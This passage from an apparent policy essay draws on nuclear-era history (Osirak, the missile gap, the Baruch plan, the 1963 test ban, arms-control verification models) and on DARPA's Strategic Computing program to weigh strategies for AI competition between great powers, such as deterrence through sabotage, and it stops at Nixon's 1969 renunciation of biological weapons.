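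Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Three conditions made an attack or serious consideration of one more likely: the two countries had fought before, the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm to their own interests when they see a particular country's bomb as a serious threat. Another team later reran the calculation for previous conflict and got the same result, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the theory on new cases.

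In 1964, China met all three conditions from Washington's point of view, since the two countries had fought in Korea a decade earlier. The United States considered an attack but did not carry one out. The conditions therefore better predict whether leaders will consider an attack than whether they will launch one. The United States and China still meet them today. Delaney suggests that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, which is similar to the exception Johnson's advisers made.

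But the states in Fuhrmann's count of targets did not have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both do. Attackers who were not deterred by the retaliation those states could threaten might be deterred by the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. Even so, leaders who consider an attack on a data center much less serious than an attack on a city may wrongly expect their rival to agree.

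### What did the attack on Osirak achieve?

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. People who favor preventive attacks often cite this as a success, because Iraq still had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States and its allies ten years later.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a covert nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to the bomb, but by 1991, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build one. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the attack delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium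 for a bomb.

*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, takes a more favorable view. It credits the attacks on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 with delaying both programs much longer than the physical damage alone would have, given later events. Inspectors dismantled the Iraqi program after the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria fell into civil war in 2011. Without those events, the delays might have been shorter. INSS also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from the two attacks and made their facilities harder to hit.

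The main disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the attack. Israel made Saddam Hussein's task harder if he was going to seek a bomb anyway, but the attack may have persuaded him to seek one if he had not yet decided. In either case, Iraq put more effort into the program and hid it better. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a brief from the journal that published Braut-Hegghammer's article, adds that an attack can give the attacker a false sense of security.

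### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, beginning a 12-day war in which the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the American campaign to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, so the results of that campaign are relevant to assessing MAIM.

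Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That is enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, to the 90 percent that weapons usually require. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since they were attacked. The Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that Iran wrote to the agency in February, calling normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the threats and attacks.

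The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Grossi: Iran's uranium likely still at Isfahan* (2026), Trump cited Iran's nuclear potential as a main reason, although he still insisted that the earlier strikes had obliterated the program. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, said that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still in the Isfahan complex, where it had been when the first war began. He based this partly on a satellite image of a truck taking 18 containers into a tunnel. Iran had also declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. Grossi said that neither war appeared to have damaged the facility.

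Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough material for ten bombs. Al Bayan's *No One Knows the Fate of the Enriched Uranium in Iran*, an Arabic report available by November, said the IAEA still could not account for the uranium. The agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan facility was.

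The attacks clearly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb. In June 2026 the IAEA said it had no proof of an organized weapons program, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. But the agency cannot see much of what it would need to, so this is less reassuring than it was before the war. It is too early to say whether Iran will respond as Iraq did.

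In one respect, it would be harder to do lasting damage to a rival's AI program, because bombs can destroy a data center but the researchers may survive, and the developer may have copies of the model's weights elsewhere. The loss of inspections in Iran is also a bad sign for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to watch each other. A country whose data centers had just been attacked would have a strong reason to hide the next ones, and its attacker would then have less information when deciding whether to strike again.

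## What happened when governments were told that a rival was ahead?

Before a government races, cuts off exports or plans an attack, its officials have to judge how close a rival is to the technology they fear. They usually have little evidence, and some of their advisers stand to gain from a particular answer. Two American cases are documented well enough to compare what officials heard with what later proved true. The first began with the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. The second was about AI, where Japan, an American ally, was supposedly ahead.

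### Sputnik and the missile gap

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans predicted from these two real achievements that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States, and this predicted lead was called the "missile gap."

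That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal post-mortem. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator John F. Kennedy repeated the warning when he ran for president in 1960.

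Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief that his country was ahead in missiles. In February 1959 he announced that it was mass-producing ICBMs. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former diplomat Greg Thielmann, quotes his boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important, as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

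The agencies could follow Soviet ICBM test flights by radar and intercept the missiles' signals, so they knew a good deal about how the missile performed. But they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in early 1961 that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They included numbers because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

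The little evidence American intelligence had pointed toward a small Soviet missile program. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, reprints an account by two of the agency's senior analysts. In late 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, it counted only 15 and concluded that the Soviets were not rushing. By April 1960 another group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts were baffled because they estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen them. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

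The table shows how the estimates of Soviet strength in mid-1961 changed.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| Later in 1960 | From about 50 launchers (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers, or about 50 according to the Air Force |
| Number found later | 4 launchers |

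The forecasts for later years were also far too high. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force expected 640, but the actual number was 91.

Bird and Bird point out that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. But self-interest can't fully explain the exaggerations, because even the Army and Navy expected about 12 times as many launchers as there were. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence in these years and estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately, which suggests that the Americans' assumptions were also at fault.

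Thielmann explains that the early forecasts described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. One faulty assumption was that this number could be compared with the number the United States actually planned to build. In January 1960 a new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably do, and that there was no missile gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson promptly held a hearing to ask why the administration had changed the basis of its estimates.

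### What Washington did about the gap

According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led to new science and engineering studies and to financial aid for college students. At the same time, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. The United States put its first ICBMs into service in 1959, a few months before the Soviet Union.

The alarm also helped secure funding for a spy satellite that could disprove it. Under pressure to find out what the Soviets had, President Eisenhower approved the CIA's Corona satellite in February 1958. The first 13 attempts failed. The fourteenth, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Eisenhower had stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because some officials hoped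 for an arms control agreement.

In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that summer, satellites had covered enough of the Soviet Union to show that many suspected launch sites were not launch sites. In September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961). They now believed that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. According to Thielmann, the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

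The Air Force still put the number at about 50, partly because it thought aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. Anyone who reasons this way will conclude that a hostile rival is well armed, whatever the photographs show. Khrushchev had in fact talked so much about his missiles because he didn't have many.

The new estimate gave the government a firmer basis for deciding which weapons to buy in 1962 and 1963, and it exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. But by then the United States had been paying for new weapons programs for several years. Kennedy, who had won the presidency partly by criticizing the gap, asked his national security adviser in 1963 for a study of how the mistake had happened.

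### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Strategic Computing Initiative

In the fall of 1981 Japan unveiled the Fifth Generation project, a government research program to build powerful computers with artificial intelligence. Some American researchers feared that Japan would exploit American ideas and get to market first. Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the heads of computer companies and lobbied the Pentagon.

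The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already considering a large computing program of its own. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) trace the idea to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn thought that the government had badly underfunded his field in the 1970s and that computer chips, computer design and AI were all ready for major advances. His proposal reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, at about the time of the Japanese announcement. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence.

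Cooper did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat. He believed that Japan mainly wanted computers that could translate languages, and that it had chosen a poor technical approach. But the project was, in Roland and Shiman's words, "a potent political lever" for getting money. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for about $650 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the amount by citing a Japanese plan to spend five times as much as the United States on AI technology.

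The warning had some basis. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn feared that the same could happen in AI, which he called the last bastion of American leadership in computing. But companies can improve memory chips by manufacturing them better, whereas nobody knew how to build the intelligent machines Kahn had in mind, so Japan's success in chips was weak evidence that it would succeed in AI.

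By May 1983 Kahn had written another version, in which the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival. Members of Congress and their aides had told Cooper that he could sell the program if he had a clear proposal, and Cooper wanted the proposal to include military products. Kahn added some, along with research on chips that could survive the effects of a nuclear explosion. The main areas of research stayed the same when the rival changed, so fear of either country is unlikely to be why the program's designers wanted it.

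The final plan, in October 1983, promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The vehicle was supposed to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back. It would need an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules, that could run about 7,000 rules a second, while existing ones ran 50 to 100.

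DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on the effort between 1983 and 1993, but Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA had commissioned their book and then withdrew its support, worried that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavorable one. The historians had insisted on controlling their conclusions, so their verdict is more credible than the agency's own would be.

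Computers in the program became much faster, but the software did not keep up. Roland and Shiman also blame a conflict that the plan never resolved. Kahn wanted to support basic technology and see what came of it, while Cooper wanted to start from military products and work backward. The managers of those products had to design them around research breakthroughs that had not happened yet.

Some of the results were still useful. By 1989 one system could recognize a thousand spoken words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy. In 1990 the military used a program called DART to help plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Such planning had previously taken days or weeks. The initiative also funded computers with many processors working at once, which became the center of a new federal program in high-performance computing in the early 1990s. *ARPA and SCI*, a review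 of the book, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

The Japanese project had a similar outcome. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported on a conference at Argonne, an American government laboratory, where experts were impressed by the Japanese machine and thought the project had advanced computer technology. But the project had moved away from advancing AI. The United States had entered a race to build intelligent machines when neither country was able to build them.

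### High technology in postwar Britain

Postwar British governments also spent heavily on national "high technology" programs because they believed a country needs its own advanced industries. The best known is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain developed with France. The aircraft worked, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it. *When Missions Fail*, a study by Tom Kelsey from the Blavatnik School of Government, draws lessons from this troubled record for politicians who now seek prosperity and security through cutting-edge technology. Kelsey recommends working with allies and international business, and is wary of governments' focus on keeping capabilities national.

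His advice depends on which country is ahead. The United States could buy memory chips from Japan, at some cost to its own industry, but it could not have relied on the Soviet Union for missiles.

### What did the warnings change?

Much of what followed Sputnik would probably have happened without the missile gap. The science programs and student aid were reactions to what the Soviet Union had already done in 1957, and didn't need a false forecast about 1961 to justify them. In its post-mortem, the CIA stated that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA was judging its own work, but the order of events supports its conclusion, since Sputnik was in orbit before the agencies produced their figure of 500.

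The weapons programs are harder to judge. The United States was already developing several ICBMs, and a successful Soviet test would have made them more urgent under any president. Bird and Bird count about a dozen programs but do not separate those the government started after 1957 from those it only accelerated, so the alarm could have created at most that many. The forecasts probably affected the size and speed of the buildup more than the decision to build missiles.

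The evidence of what would have happened anyway is better for computing. The new money was added to DARPA's existing computing budget. The Pentagon had begun a separate program for faster military chips in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement, and planned to spend $320.5 million on it. President Reagan was also increasing the defense budget sharply. Without the Fifth Generation, Kahn would probably have received some of his money later, and with less emphasis on AI's "last bastion".

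The warnings about Japan had more influence on private companies. Roland and Shiman credit Dertouzos's alarm with helping to create a research consortium that 19 companies had joined when it opened in 1983. Its members spent $300 million over the next eight years. Industry had shown little enthusiasm for DARPA's program, so the consortium was not simply another channel for government money.

Citing a military threat also changed what researchers had to promise. Kahn's first proposal was mostly a plan for basic research, with one or two military uses at the end. The version DARPA sold to Congress had robots, deadlines and numerical targets. It drew opposition from a new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose members objected to "killer robots". Today, someone who presents AI as a military matter to get funds for safety research could face the same difficulty, because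 the officials who pay for the research will expect something they can use.

Neither case shows that warnings about a rival set off a complete arms race, which would require the rival to respond to the American buildup. Japan, as an ally, had no military reason to respond. The Soviet Union added ICBMs quickly once its better model was ready, going from 4 launchers in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 the year after that. The American analysts who revised the estimate in September 1961 believed Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred all along, but they also expected American weapons to increasingly influence Soviet plans. The growth therefore fits either an arms race or a plan the Soviets would have carried out anyway.

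The missile gap does show that a country can harm itself by exaggerating its strength. Khrushchev's boasts may have won him some prestige, but they gave Americans a reason to build missiles faster than he could. A Chinese or American laboratory that overstates its progress to impress investors may unintentionally have a similar effect on a foreign government.

### The trouble with a list of false alarms

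Historians write about the missile gap because the warning was wrong, so a list of such cases cannot show that warnings about a rival are usually false. Thielmann argues that Americans repeatedly tried to close gaps during the rest of the Cold War and later learned that Moscow had been struggling to catch up. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that talk of an "arms race" is usually a rhetorical tool for raising spending or criticising whoever is in office. Both may be right about their examples, but neither counts how many of all the warnings made in a given period came true.

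Germany's rearmament in the 1930s is the obvious counterexample. People in Britain warned that Germany was becoming dangerous, and they were right. Lewis himself describes the British and American buildups that followed as "last-minute". The serious mistake in that case was responding too slowly, and distrusting all warnings about a rival's strength would have made it worse.

Other warnings correctly predicted a threat but expected it too soon. Thielmann criticises a 1998 commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, which concluded that several countries with new missile programs could have ICBMs within five years. None did within that time, but North Korea tested one in 2017. A warning can also look false if the government acts on it and the rival gives up in response.

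Even during the missile gap, one warning about Soviet missiles was accurate. The September 1961 estimate, which found that the Soviet Union had very few of the intercontinental missiles Americans feared, also confirmed what the agencies had believed about its medium-range missiles. The Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for these, mostly within range of NATO targets in Europe.

The same analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. By then they had identified launch sites under construction and knew that one took about two years to build, whereas their 1957 forecasts had relied on test flights and guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted. Most claims about which country will reach superintelligence first are more like the 1957 forecasts. Published test results show what a laboratory's models can do now, and data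 centers can be counted, but nobody knows how much more computing power or time it would take to reach superintelligence.

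## When has fear of a weapon led rivals to limit it?

Belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union gave Americans a reason to build more missiles. But in 1963, two years after satellite images showed that the gap did not exist, the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1972 they both signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Fear of the weapons contributed to both agreements, but it had not been enough to produce one in 1946, when the atomic bomb was new and only the United States had it.

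### The plans of 1946

Some of the first warnings about the atomic bomb came from scientists who had worked on it. In June 1945, a month before the first test, a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck told the US government that other countries would soon build their own bombs. It expected an arms race unless governments agreed on international control.

That December, Secretary of State James Byrnes took an American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy to Moscow. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised him by agreeing, with one exception. On security matters, they wanted the commission to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto, rather than the General Assembly, where most members were closer to the United States.

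Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson then led a committee to decide what Washington should propose. The committee appointed a board of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. In the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants describe more than seven weeks of nearly full-time work, including visits to the bomb plants and days of talks with scientists, industrial experts and geologists.

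The consultants had to deal with a problem: the same materials and plants can serve power stations and bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) observe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals of the time began with this point. The consultants did not think inspectors could police national atomic industries, so they recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere. An inspector who found a secret uranium plant would not have to work out what it was for, because any such plant outside the Authority would break the rules.

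President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Acheson and Lilienthal had deliberately left out enforcement so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch kept the Authority but called for "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no country able to veto it.

He presented the plan on June 14, 1946, as a matter of human survival, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses the passage as an epigraph.

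Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order of the steps. He proposed that governments first agree to a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, and only then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed. He accepted the need for control and inspection bodies but refused to give up the veto on sanctions. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* quotes him dismissing as "light-minded" Baruch's suggestion that only future violators would want a veto.

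Baruch did not bargain either. Time's contemporary report, *Atomic Age*, describes him as treating the slightest change to his plan as an outrage and giving Gromyko three days to agree. It also criticizes the plan's penalties, since a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to accept its punishment. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on December 31, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

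### Where national advantage took over

The two sides disagreed about who would take the first risk, and this was a more basic problem than Baruch's penalties, which get much of the blame. Under the American plan, international control would come in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system worked. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while its rival was still armed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States was also bringing its troops home from Europe and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army.

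Acheson's committee had also insisted on a step-by-step transition. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. So even before Baruch revised the plan, the American position favored the United States, which would disarm last. The two governments distrusted each other, so this was a reasonable precaution for Washington but made the offer unattractive to Moscow.

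The Soviet government may never have shared the aim of protecting everyone. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's personal files, mostly from the last three months of 1946, which show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. But according to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs.

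A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed too. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that how to enforce a deal matters only once rivals are open to making one.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The members unanimously opposed it, and most warned that the bomb could become a weapon of genocide.

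Two of the members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, so the pledge might work even without inspectors. Supporters of the bomb, including the physicist Edward Teller, answered that the Soviet Union might build one first. By the usual account, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. On January 31, 1950, he announced that work would go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a smaller one in 1953.

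The scientists used the technology framing, but Truman based his decision on the rival framing. He was right that Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Truman decided without asking the Soviet government whether it would accept a limit.

### Why do great powers treat a danger to everyone as a national problem?

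Nathan Sears set out to answer this question in the study Futerman relied on. *Two meetings*, a short memoir in Global Policy by someone who knew him, recalls that he began his doctorate with ideas about why great powers fail to deal with existential risks and finished with a theory of "macrosecuritisation failure". On the last day of his life, in 2023, he presented the theory at a conference in Montréal.

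Sears took his standard of success from the Copenhagen School. Hobson and Corry explain that he applied the school's theory to human-made threats to humanity. By this standard, a famous speech or a widely signed petition is only an attempt. It succeeds if the great powers accept that humanity is in danger and act on it. The 1946 attempt at international control fails this test, and so would a treaty that made the nuclear arms race cleaner without ending it.

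Sears blamed the failures on great-power rivalry, because a state that sees another as its main threat will judge a new weapon by how it changes the balance of power between them. He rejected this way of thinking and, in a passage quoted by Lewis-Jones, challenged the "primacy of national security", arguing that in an age of existential threats everyone's security depends on the survival of humanity.

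The events of 1946 to 1950 fit this explanation well. But the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they agreed to limits in 1963 and 1972, so rivalry alone can't explain which weapons they limited. It better explains why they never came close to giving up nuclear weapons altogether.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for the cause in the system of sovereign states. Someone who warns that a weapon could end human history implies that this system must change, because it lets states keep such weapons. Officials whose jobs depend on the system tend to "eternalize" the threat, or treat it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the 1940s talks on atomic energy and in climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992.

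If Sears is right, better relations between great powers should make it easier to protect humanity. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation implies that even friendly governments will resist a plan that takes away much of their sovereignty. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned mines and factories inside every country. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 required no such ownership, but they also followed some improvement in relations, so they are compatible with both explanations.

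### How the bomb became locked in

Neither explanation fully accounts for why the bomb was even harder to give up after the danger had become obvious. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations that builds on Sears's work, gives two reasons.

One obstacle to limiting a weapon is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology. A technology is easiest to stop when it is new, but at that stage people do not agree on how dangerous it is. In 1946 leading scientists and some politicians called for international control of nuclear weapons or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and military plans around nuclear weapons,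 which made them very hard to give up.

The other reason is that people believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive if deterrence fails. Deterrence will probably not fail in any one year. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year. The total risk is then about 4 percent over a president's four-year term, but 63 percent over a century. Each generation gets most of the benefit of deterrence while leaving much of the danger to other countries and to people not yet born, and the next generation has the same incentive to keep the weapons.

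Surveys suggest that ordinary people don't reason coldly about nuclear war. Many Americans and Russians have thought it could well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. Researchers in the 1980s found that people saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) finds a similar problem of timing in nuclear power and synthetic biology. Early on, countries struggle to agree on strong rules because of uncertainty and differences in their capabilities. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then companies, governments and existing rules have adapted to the technology. States tend to make the old rules more binding without changing much of what they require.

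According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, the same could happen with AI. Alignment may be a long and messy process, and a solution may not last, although people often think the danger from superintelligence will pass once somebody solves alignment. If the risk seemed low at every stage, each government could find it worthwhile to go one step further.

The comparison is strongest for AI systems that armies and companies come to depend on. It is weaker for a single system that nobody has built yet, because giving it up would not require anyone to dismantle anything.

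### What inspectors see

The Cold War rivals limited some weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a theory about inspections to explain which ones.

Rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less, but Coe and Vaynman think they rarely do because inspections would reveal too much. A state can usually prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in, but someone who checks a base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Many other scholars have blamed the lack of agreements on the fear of secret cheating.

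This is the conflict between transparency and security that Katzke and Futerman cite. To work out how much inspectors must be able to see, Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model, given here in a simplified form that treats future gains as equal to present ones. The model has these variables:

- **Chance of success (λ)** is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon.
- **Chance of detection (τ)** is the chance that the other side notices the work if it has not yet succeeded.
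- **Savings (S)** are what the two states together gain by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- **Gain from the weapon (G)** is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished.
- **Cost (k)** is the cost of the secret work.

A state can be deterred from cheating if the most it can lose, multiplied by the chance that the other side finds out, is at least its expected gain from trying: (λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k. The chance of being found out includes the chance of finishing the weapon, since a finished weapon also reveals the cheating.

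Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of success, the agreement needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting it. If better technology raises the chance of success to 15 percent, the agreement needs a 76 percent chance of detection. If the inspected state cannot safely reveal enough to give the other side more than a 60 percent chance of detection, an agreement is possible when the chance of success is 10 percent but not when it is 15 percent.

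The model implies that two states could always agree to limit a weapon that could decide a war, however great the advantage from cheating, if inspections detected all cheating and revealed nothing else. If one state cheated, the other would know at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. In practice, inspectors would need to know what to look for, which is a demanding assumption for a technology that could advance through an idea nobody expects.

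Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. They did not limit aircraft or armies. A factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so verifying a limit would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, which its navy minister, the First Lord of the Admiralty, called the "bareness of the cupboard".

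American and Soviet officials also understood that the inspections needed to verify an arms agreement could expose military secrets. A CIA report from 1951 advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could show whether the Soviets were complying. In 1964 the two countries failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, partly because it would have required inspections that neither wanted. By 1972 they could count each other's missile silos from space, and that year they signed the SALT I agreement.

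Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed inspections but protected the secrets of key installations. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

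The third case was Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons by the late 1990s but still obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had used earlier inspection teams for spying. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons.

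Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But they chose the cases for variety and did not examine every failed negotiation, so their study shows that the problem was important in some very large arms races but does not show how often it was decisive.

### The test ban of 1963

The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty grew out of public anger about fallout, the radioactive material that nuclear explosions spread. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Its fallout contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found radioactive strontium-90 from the tests in milk and in children's teeth. American parents had as much reason to worry about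 American tests as about Soviet ones.

Negotiations began in 1958, and the two sides soon disagreed about underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States and Britain wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet Union argued that mandatory inspections would amount to espionage (Coe and Vaynman, appendix). It later accepted a few inspections in principle, but the United States wanted at least seven a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. Meanwhile, a voluntary pause in testing had collapsed in 1961.

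In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In a speech the following June, President Kennedy asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and promised not to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back. Negotiators in Moscow then finished a treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without sending inspectors.

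The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not end the arms race. Both countries tested more after 1963 than before, nearly always underground. The US military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continue at full strength, and McNamara saw an American advantage in the ban. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John Maurer argues that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. He therefore warns against taking negotiations as proof that rivals have become more cooperative.

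It is hard to say how much the Cuban missile crisis contributed to the treaty. The crisis frightened both leaders and gave them a reason to show they could work together. But the talks had started four years earlier, and both governments wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. With the dispute over underground tests set aside, they might have signed a similar treaty a little later without the crisis.

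### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did this without a recent crisis comparable to the one over Cuba, and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

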